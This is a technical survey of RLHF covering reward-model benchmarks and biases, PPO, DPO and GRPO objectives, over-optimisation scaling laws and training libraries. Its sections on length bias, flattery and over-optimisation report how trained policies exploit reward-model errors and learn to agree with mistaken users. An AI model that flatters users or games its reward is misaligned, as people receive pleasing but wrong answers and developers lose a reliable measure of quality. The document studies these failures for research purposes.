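RewardBench 2 scores predicted RLHF results much less well. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the policy to roughly 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because their developers had built them from a different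 Llama 3.1 variant than the policy. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to rule out a bad reward model for RLHF, but not to pick the best of several decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model rather than downloading the finished reward model.

### The leading open reward models

The Skywork-Reward-V2 family, eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were the leading reward models in 2025. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. To decide which pairs to trust, they first had annotators check a small share. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human decisions as examples in the prompt. After each of eight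 rounds, the team looked for more pairs like those the current reward model had got wrong. Automatic filters then screened the remaining pairs, leaving 26 million pairs for training.

The table shows scores that Liu and colleagues reported and those that *Skill-RM* (2026) reported for its own system, a language model that judges using written evaluation procedures. RM-Bench tests whether style skews a model's scoring of substance, and JudgeBench tests whether a model can recognise correct answers to difficult questions.

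| Model | Year | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 2024 | 8 billion | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 v0.2 | 2024 | 27 billion | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| INF-ORM | 2024 | 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 | 2025 | 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
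| Skill-RM | 2026 | 27 billion | – | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one on every test, and a year later it was still within about a point of Skill-RM on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the data, since they used the plain Bradley–Terry loss. In a trial, a model trained on about 290,000 pairs from an earlier version of the dataset beat the previous best open model, whereas 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement.

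The experiments also provide evidence on whether AI labels can replace human ones. Filtering pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering with human annotators. In a separate comparison, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 when they had written guidance, search engines and AI assistants. The gains seem to come from careful checking, which people don't always do without such help.

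Rankings of reward models on general benchmarks may not hold in specialised work. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists separate benchmarks for web agents, answers based on retrieved documents, and images, and concludes that results depend heavily on the task.

### Length, flattery and other faults

A reward model can do well on these benchmarks and still make systematic mistakes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such mistakes in five public reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from OpenAssistant.

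Researchers measured the effect of length by pairing wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right ones, which averaged either 171 words or, after padding, 477. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but usually picked the right one once it was padded. Several newer models erred in the opposite direction, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers and appear to have overcorrected. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model and 0.27 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some correlation is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information.

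The test for flattery used only questions that a reward model had got right on its own. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. The rate was 31% for the Skywork Llama model, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, and 58% for the Allen Institute's model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a similar problem. For a substantial share of prompts that contained a misconception, public reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with it than to responses that corrected it.

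Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". RLHF with such a reward model would push a policy towards sounding certain. All five models were sensitive to the order of multiple-choice options, and their scores correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. On RM-Bench, INF-ORM's accuracy fell from 80% on normal pairs to 54% on the hardest, where the worse response has the more attractive style. The Skywork Llama model's accuracy fell from 95% to 86.5%.

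Some of these faults are easy to reduce in an open model. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activations for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers and took the average difference. They then removed that component from the activations before the model computed a score. The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and position, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. It failed for flattery, because it also made the models less likely to side with users who were right. Correcting one fault can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that length and flattery are closely linked inside reward models, and that a policy trained to exploit one also drifts towards the other.

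### Should developers publish reward models?

The main argument for publishing reward models is that it lets outsiders see what a model's training rewards. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, up to 256,000 of them. Versions of "love" scored highest with a model built on Google's Gemma, while a model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences but built on Llama, favoured "freedom". They also found that the models gave unduly low scores to words for some groups, including Jews and Black people, perhaps as a side effect of training for harmlessness.

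The follow-up *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced the first difference to the base models. The researchers trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a gap remained with a third base model, Qwen. Part of what a reward model favours therefore comes from text its base model was trained on before any labeller was involved. The scored answers were single words, so they show a leaning rather than how a finished chatbot would behave. The method requires the scores themselves, so nobody could have found this leaning from a chatbot's replies alone.

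*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up ratings on named qualities, each with a visible weight. A language model chose the training preferences by following Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages flattery, but the fitted weight on flattery was positive. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could see the error and correct it by requiring that weight to be zero or below.

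Open reward models could also let smaller developers skip the expensive work of collecting comparisons, and let specialists point out where a model scores answers in their subject wrongly. If a few companies' reward models shape the answers that very many people receive, those people arguably have a claim to know which kinds of answers the models score highly.

The usual objection to publishing a reward model is that people can game it. If a developer used a published reward model to filter web pages for training data, website owners could write pages to score well, as they already do for search engines. Less careful developers might also train too hard against the reward model and release models that exploit its mistakes. Secrecy does little to prevent this second problem, because a policy can exploit a private reward model just as well through the scores it receives in training. It helps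 more with the first, since outsiders who can run a reward model can easily test thousands of phrasings.

One proposed answer is to publish the reward model used for training and keep another hidden for testing. Machine-learning contests already do something similar with data. In a 2024 competition to predict Chatbot Arena votes, the organisers released 55,000 conversations and kept 25,000 for the final test, according to Interconnects. Testing on a hidden model would reveal tricks that work only on the public one, but not faults the two models share. Shared faults may be numerous, since all five models in Fein and colleagues' study favoured agreement with mistaken users, and many leading models share a base or training data. The hidden model should therefore have a different base and training data, and someone trustworthy would have to inspect it because the public could not. Fresh human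 comparisons would be a more independent test, but they are too expensive to repeat for every new model.

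## How the language model is trained against the reward

The last stage of RLHF trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model without moving too far from the starting model.

### The objective

Developers look for the policy π with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In *Lecture 4* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a typical range for β. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that most post-training, including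 SFT, fits this general form.

The training software estimates the divergence by averaging ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x), the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, over responses that the policy has written. Suppose these responses score 2.9 on average, β is 0.05 and the divergence is 10. The penalty is then 0.5, and the objective is 2.4. If further training raised the average score to 3.1 but the divergence to 20, the penalty would be 1 and the objective would fall to 2.1.

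A divergence of 10 means that a typical response is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely under the policy as under the reference model. For a 200-token response, this amounts to making each token about 5% more likely.

The penalty also protects the coherence of the text much better than its variety, because it averages over text that the policy writes. It is large when the policy often produces something the reference model almost never would, such as a string of rare tokens that happens to get an undeserved high score from the reward model, but small when the policy stops producing some kinds of text. If the policy stopped producing half of the reference model's responses (by probability) and kept the rest in proportion, the divergence would be only 0.69, which at a β of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.03 points.

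### One step of PPO

Each PPO step begins with a batch of prompts, typically 256 to 1,024. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores the finished responses. The software then compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each token in the responses. It deducts a penalty at each token based on the difference, and adds the reward model's score at the last token.

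A result of 2.4 means little on its own, since responses to one prompt might usually score 3 and responses to another 1. PPO therefore trains a value model, another copy of the language model, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the actual result minus the prediction. If the value model predicted 2.0 and the response scored 2.4, the advantage is 0.4, and training makes the response more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely. Because the value model predicts at every token, the advantage can also vary within a response. If the prediction drops sharply when the response introduces a false claim, the tokens that introduced it can receive a negative advantage even though the whole response scored well.

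The last part of the step is the update. For each token, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1, and ε is usually 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2. If its advantage is positive, the formula stops encouraging it once the probability reaches 12%. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 8%. There is no such limit when the probability has moved the wrong way, so the update can still correct the mistake.

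Generating text takes a lot of compute, so clipping is useful because it makes it safer to train on each batch several times, typically two to six. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the starting model.

Each step needs the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model. Developers can't compute the scores or predictions in advance, because the policy changes after every batch and so do its responses. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Lambert estimates that each of the four takes about 14 gigabytes, or 56 in total. That would fill 70% of an H100 processor's memory before counting the gradients and other working data for the policy and value model, which are still being trained. Some developers save memory by having these two models share most of their weights.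 The value model also often causes trouble, because poor early predictions give poor advantages. For this reason, OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model from the reward model, and the Allen Institute for AI did the same for Tülu 3.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any fresh responses. Lambert gives the full derivation, which starts from the same objective. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective is

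π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. With a β of 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model. Dividing by Z(x), a sum over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best one because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

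The formula is no use for direct calculation, because nobody can sum over every possible response. But it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the loss for training a reward model gives the DPO loss:

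loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The policy takes the place of the reward model. Its score for a response is β times the change in the response's log-probability since training began. At the start both scores are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, with a β of 0.1, the gap between their scores is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47.

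DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Since the responses never change, developers can run the reference model over the dataset once, store its probabilities and remove it from memory. The method spread quickly after researchers found that it needed unusually low learning rates.

One weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. If the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 1 and that of the rejected one fell by 6, the loss would still be 0.47. Lambert reports that in practice both often fall. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the preference data, and the training does not measure their quality.

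### GRPO and group averages

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in its work on mathematical reasoning. Like PPO, GRPO trains on fresh responses and uses clipping, but it has no value model. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and their average reward replaces the value model's prediction.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1. The average is 1, so they differ from it by 1, 0, −1 and 0. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which is the square root of (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.71. The advantages are therefore 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Every token in the first response receives a push of 1.41, and every token in the third receives the opposite. (Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gets 1.22.)

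Subtracting the average suits reward models because their scores are only comparable within a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00 would give practically the same advantages as the example above, even though differences that small are probably noise in the reward model. When a program marks answers right or wrong, the division gives rare successes a larger advantage. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. Some researchers have proposed removing the division because it gives more weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Lambert counters that a single success on a hard problem may be what a model should learn from.

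| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses | Fresh from the policy | Fresh, several per prompt | From a fixed dataset |
| Models in memory | Four | Three with a reward model | Two, or one with stored probabilities |
| Baseline for a response | Value model's prediction | Average of its group | The other response in the pair |
| Credit within a response | Separate for each token | Same for every token | None separately assigned |
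| KL penalty | Deducted from the reward | Added to the loss | Built into the loss through β |

Jiang and colleagues describe a recent shift from PPO towards GRPO and other methods without a value model. Much of that work is in RLVR, which doesn't need a reward model either. Lambert writes that many developers of reasoning models have switched off the KL penalty.

### PPO and DPO compared

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed open comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute for AI had built on Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets to measure the effect of the data. They also trained it with PPO on five of those datasets, using the same preference pairs to train the reward model. They then tested the models on factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following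 instructions.

PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across the five datasets. Its largest gains were 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

Changing the preference data made more difference than changing the algorithm. According to Interconnects, DPO on HH-RLHF raised the SFT model's average score by 1.3 points. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2. Some of UltraFeedback's advantage may arise because GPT-4 both labelled the dataset and judges AlpacaEval, one of the tests. The researchers then tried using a reward model with 70 billion parameters and adding more prompts about reasoning. The larger reward model helped with mathematics, but neither change reliably raised the overall average.

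Ivison and colleagues also found PPO ahead when they started from Llama 3, though Lambert, a co-author, wrote soon afterwards that the team had had less success with PPO on newer base models. Lambert also called the PPO models "extremely yappy" despite their high AlpacaEval scores, even on the version that adjusts for length.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) favours PPO more strongly. Carefully tuned PPO outperformed DPO throughout its experiments, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming. People in industry had privately made even larger claims to Lambert, saying that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". Nobody outside those companies can check such figures or find out which tests they refer to.

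More recent evidence suggests a smaller gap. In the RewardBench 2 experiments of 2025, PPO with a decent reward model only matched DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs. Malik and colleagues designed those experiments to compare reward models, so the results compare the algorithms only roughly. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert concludes that DPO and its variants are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO. PPO is also easier to get wrong. In the open reproduction of OpenAI's summariser, which a later section covers, the runs with the smallest models failed.

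For a group with limited money, better preference data is probably the first thing to pay for. DPO also leaves more time to improve that data, because each experiment is faster and cheaper.

### The dispute over on-policy training

Much of the remaining disagreement is about where the training responses come from. On-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO train on responses that the current policy has just generated. Standard DPO is off-policy because its pairs come from other models or an earlier version of the policy.

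Supporters of on-policy training argue that a model should learn from its own mistakes. If a policy apologises twice in every answer, PPO will generate such answers and the reward model can give them low scores. DPO can correct the problem only if its dataset contains such answers. It also can't correct the probability it shifts onto responses outside its dataset, which may be one reason for its lower results. Ivison and colleagues cite other work from 2024 in which on-policy data improved training. Lambert describes growing evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning makes models less likely to memorise examples or lose earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty.

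Defenders of off-policy training reply that any loss in quality is small and that good pairs can make up for it. In 2024, Tülu 3 combined its own model's responses with those of other models in its DPO data. A year later, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently used pairs in which neither response came from the model in training. The chosen response came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The theory behind this, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

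DPO can also use on-policy data. In online DPO, the current policy writes new pairs of responses during training, a reward model or AI judge labels them, and the DPO loss is used to update the policy. This removes DPO's main handicap, but also much of its simplicity. In mid-2024 Lambert observed that everyone was recommending online DPO, yet it had not produced meaningfully better models. Lambert now expects reinforcement learning to extend its lead over DPO, mainly because developers are building better software for it to train reasoning models. If that happens, some of the advantage will come from better engineering rather than from on-policy data.

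### Over-optimisation

All of these methods can train a policy too far. At first, the policy's responses improve as its reward rises, but beyond some point the reward keeps rising while quality falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy still earns high rewards on new prompts, but those rewards no longer track what people want. Lambert lists signs of over-optimisation in early chatbots, including stock phrases such as "Certainly!", constant apologies and flattery.

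Measuring the effect with people would require new human judgements at many points in many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model in place of human labellers. This "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses were really improving.

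They used either PPO or best-of-n sampling, with the proxy picking the best of n responses. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The first term describes the early improvement and the second the damage that builds up with distance. Take best-of-n with illustrative values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b. The gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, a divergence of 4. By the time d reaches 4, a divergence of 16, the responses are no better than at the start. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

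PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Picking the best of 1,000 responses produces a KL divergence of only 5.9. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

Gao and colleagues considered two main causes of the fall in real quality. One is random error in the proxy. If the errors vary as much as real quality does, about half of any gain in the proxy's score comes from error. But under their assumptions, random error only makes the real gains smaller and can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, which is that the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

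Because the gold standard was a model, these experiments leave out the errors that human labellers make, such as the preference for copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 work. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic provide some evidence from human data. They divided their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. Lambert reports that after about 150,000 training samples, further increases in that reward model's scores no longer came with increases in the other's.

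### Open replications

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's private models, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar design with models that anyone can download. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, and their proxies were Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts by having it choose among up to 8,192 responses.

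The highest gold score reached before over-optimisation set in grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, but the logarithm alone explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence that returns diminish quickly.

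Aouad and colleagues also derived the pattern mathematically, in a simplified model where response quality is normally distributed. The greatest possible gain is proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the dataset's size, whichever is smaller. If developers allow less divergence than the data supports, they waste some of the data, and if they allow more, they risk over-optimisation. The divergence they allow should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

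The pattern held when a third of the labels were reversed at random. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a direct approximation of the ideal policy from the DPO derivation. However, they did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, so the result has not been tested with PPO or GRPO.

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured real quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' answers with human-written ones. As DPO and similar methods moved further from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. This suggests that over-optimisation comes from learning from a limited set of comparisons, with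 or without a separate reward model.

### Which remedies work

Researchers have proposed many remedies for over-optimisation and measured fewer. The table lists the main results from these experiments.

| Remedy | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Higher peak and less decline | Gao and colleagues |
| More comparisons | Almost no benefit below about 2,000, then slowing gains | Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues |
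| More passes over the same comparisons | No benefit from four passes instead of one | Gao and colleagues |
| Larger policy | Smaller improvement, about the same over-optimisation | Gao and colleagues |
| KL penalty | Same effect as stopping earlier | Gao and colleagues |
| Correction for length in DPO | No cure, and possibly harmful | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* |

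The result for the KL penalty is surprising, given how widely developers use it. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance without raising the gold score. Lambert writes in his textbook that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, but gives no measurements. Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might depend on their particular settings, and PPO's clipping was already slowing the policy's movement. Even if their finding holds more generally, the penalty is useful for limiting how far the policy moves, because stopping training at the right moment requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model, and developers often lack one.

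Lambert also suggests using larger policies, which could earn more reward while diverging less from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found little support for this when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Another proposal is to average or otherwise combine several reward models, so that a policy has to exploit errors in all of them at once. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier studies found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation but, in the words of one study's title, "do not eliminate" it. Ensembles can't help much with errors that all the reward models share.

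The most direct remedy for the suspected cause is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, so that its training data follows the policy. Gao and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that dividing the same total distance into k rounds would add b·d·ln k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.4 times b·d, and sixteen rounds only twice that. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up from round to round.

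## The software that runs the training

PPO and GRPO alternate between generating responses with the policy and updating its weights. These two steps suit different software and different arrangements of GPUs. Open libraries have improved since 2020 largely through better ways of combining the two steps.

### Why generation and training conflict

A language model writes one token at a time, and the GPU must reread the model's weights from memory for every token. Memory speed therefore limits generation, and much of the GPU's capacity for arithmetic goes unused unless it writes many responses at once. Training processes all the tokens of a finished response together, so arithmetic speed limits it instead. As a result, training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs may call for splitting it into eight parts, one per GPU, while generation can run faster with four copies, each spread over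 two GPUs (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *HybridFlow*).

Developers normally generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and train with other software such as DeepSpeed, FSDP or Megatron. The training software must then send the updated weights to the inference engine at every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this transfer is 140 gigabytes and can take more than a third of the step's time when the two programs use different GPUs.

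Generating responses often takes most of the training time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) works through a GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight responses to each. On one H100, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about three minutes to write those 512 responses if each has 2,000 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model writing 32,000 tokens of reasoning per response needs about 3.7 hours. Responses also vary in length, and the update can't start until the model has finished the longest one.

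Limited memory makes the problem worse. On a shared GPU, PPO's four models and their training data leave less memory for generation, so the policy generates fewer responses at once and the step takes longer.

### TRL, trlX and OpenRLHF

TRL, now Hugging Face's main post-training library, began as a new version of Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 code. It let anyone who could already use Hugging Face's models train them with PPO. Early versions kept everything on the same GPUs and saved memory by merging the policy and value models. Merging the two ruled out starting the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

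CarperAI built trlX for much larger models. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) recommend one set of tools for a single GPU, another for a machine with several GPUs, and Nvidia's NeMo or EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX for many machines and models that can reach 70 billion parameters or more. The largest model in their speed tests had 66 billion parameters, and they trained only half of its weights.

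Two of trlX's features save memory. One freezes the model's lower layers, so that the policy, value model and reference model can share a single copy of them. On the easy task of producing text with a positive tone, freezing about half the layers didn't lower the best reward, and it reduced larger models' memory use by nearly 50%. The other feature, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, LoRA trained 0.03% of the weights and cut memory use to a third.

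The library also offered implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which avoids generating text during training. It uses a fixed set of responses with rewards attached, and learns to estimate how much reward each possible next token will lead to. With LoRA, a 20-billion-parameter model reached its best reward in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs. Training all the model's weights took about eleven times as much GPU time (156 minutes on 32 GPUs) to reach almost the same reward. Human judges liked the models trained with ILQL slightly less than those trained with PPO. DPO is now used for much the same purpose as ILQL.

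Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat kept the models together but replaced slow generation code. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) reports that the system generated text up to nine times as fast as Hugging Face's software and, on several GPUs, ran 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast overall. In Havrilla and colleagues' tests, trlX was about as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B and found that generation took about 80% of the time. They attributed this to a lack of free memory on GPUs shared between models. Their library uses Ray, a program that coordinates work across machines, to put the policy, value, reward and reference models on separate GPUs. DeepSpeed does the training, and vLLM generates the responses on further GPUs.

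OpenRLHF took 75 minutes to run PPO on 1,024 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model and 32 Nvidia A800 GPUs, while DeepSpeed-Chat took 173 minutes. Across four model sizes, OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast. OpenRLHF's developers ran the comparison themselves, but they had tuned DeepSpeed-Chat carefully and fixed some of its bugs. At 7 billion parameters, OpenRLHF's updates were slower than DeepSpeed-Chat's because fewer GPUs worked on them, but its much faster generation more than made up for the difference.

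### verl, slime and continuous generation

Placing models on separate GPUs also has drawbacks. Some GPUs sit idle while other models finish their part of the step, and OpenRLHF's original design needed two copies of the policy, one for training and one for generation. Sheng and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, designed the library now called verl to use the same GPUs for both. It rearranges the policy's weights between the two jobs without storing a redundant copy. Developers can still choose separate GPUs where that works better.

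The verl library also made algorithms easier to change. In earlier systems, each model's program contained instructions for exchanging data with the others, so changing one model's role meant editing several programs. In verl, one central program sets the order of the steps, and each model's processes manage its GPUs. Sheng and colleagues measured verl's throughput at 1.53 to 20.57 times that of earlier systems. The range covers different algorithms, model sizes and numbers of GPUs, so it is hard to predict from it what any one project would gain.

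The developers of the GLM family of Chinese open-weight models also built slime, which has a simpler design. A single data buffer connects Megatron, which handles training, to SGLang, which handles generation. The main evidence for this design is its use at scale. According to slime's documentation, it was used to train six GLM releases, from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2.

Many current libraries can train on one batch of responses while separate GPUs generate the next. Hugging Face compared sixteen of these libraries in March 2026, including verl, slime, Ant Group's AReaL, Nvidia's NeMo RL and the Allen Institute for AI's Open Instruct. Because the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, even PPO and GRPO become somewhat off-policy. To reduce this problem, libraries discard old responses, adjust their weight in the update, or cap how many responses can wait in the queue. Lambert thinks a little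 staleness is usually harmless.

ServiceNow's PipelineRL goes furthest, replacing the weights between tokens without interrupting the response. A researcher studying a long response would therefore need to know that its beginning and end may come from different versions of the policy.

Most of these libraries are still active in late 2026. Hugging Face released *TRL v1.0* (2026) in March, with more than 75 training methods and a commitment to stability. It has continued to update the library and has added an experimental trainer that generates and trains at the same time, though Hugging Face's *Asynchronous GRPO* describes the trainer as deliberately minimal. Version 0.8.0 of verl came out in June. According to the software directory Enterprise DNA, OpenRLHF reached version 0.11.2 in September, but questions to the project take about 50 days to get a first reply. The exception is trlX, which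 a personal website, *OpenRLHF & NeMo-RL Internals*, calls "mostly archived". For a new project, Lambert suggests TRL for learning the methods and Open Instruct for research and reproduction.

### Why the same run can turn out differently

Using one program to generate text and another to train the model creates a subtle fault, because the two can assign different probabilities to the next token even when the weights and text are identical. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three causes: differences in low-level code, numerical precision and order of addition.

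The order of additions matters because computers round after each one. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model does billions of additions per token. The resulting differences are usually small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found positions where the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens.

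The policy is supposed to learn from its own responses, but a slightly different policy generates them. One correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by p/q, where p is the training program's probability for the token and q is the generating program's. If p is 0.08 and q is 0.10, the token's weight is 0.8. This corrects for the mismatch in each token's probability given the text before it, but not for the mismatch in the probability of reaching that text, which can be large in long responses. If one program made every token 0.1% more likely, a 1,000-token response would be 2.7 times as likely. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

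Sampling settings can cause a similar problem. Many developers stop the policy from choosing very unlikely tokens during generation, but the training program still counts those tokens when it computes probabilities. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek dealt with this for its V3.2 model by recording the excluded tokens and excluding them in training too.

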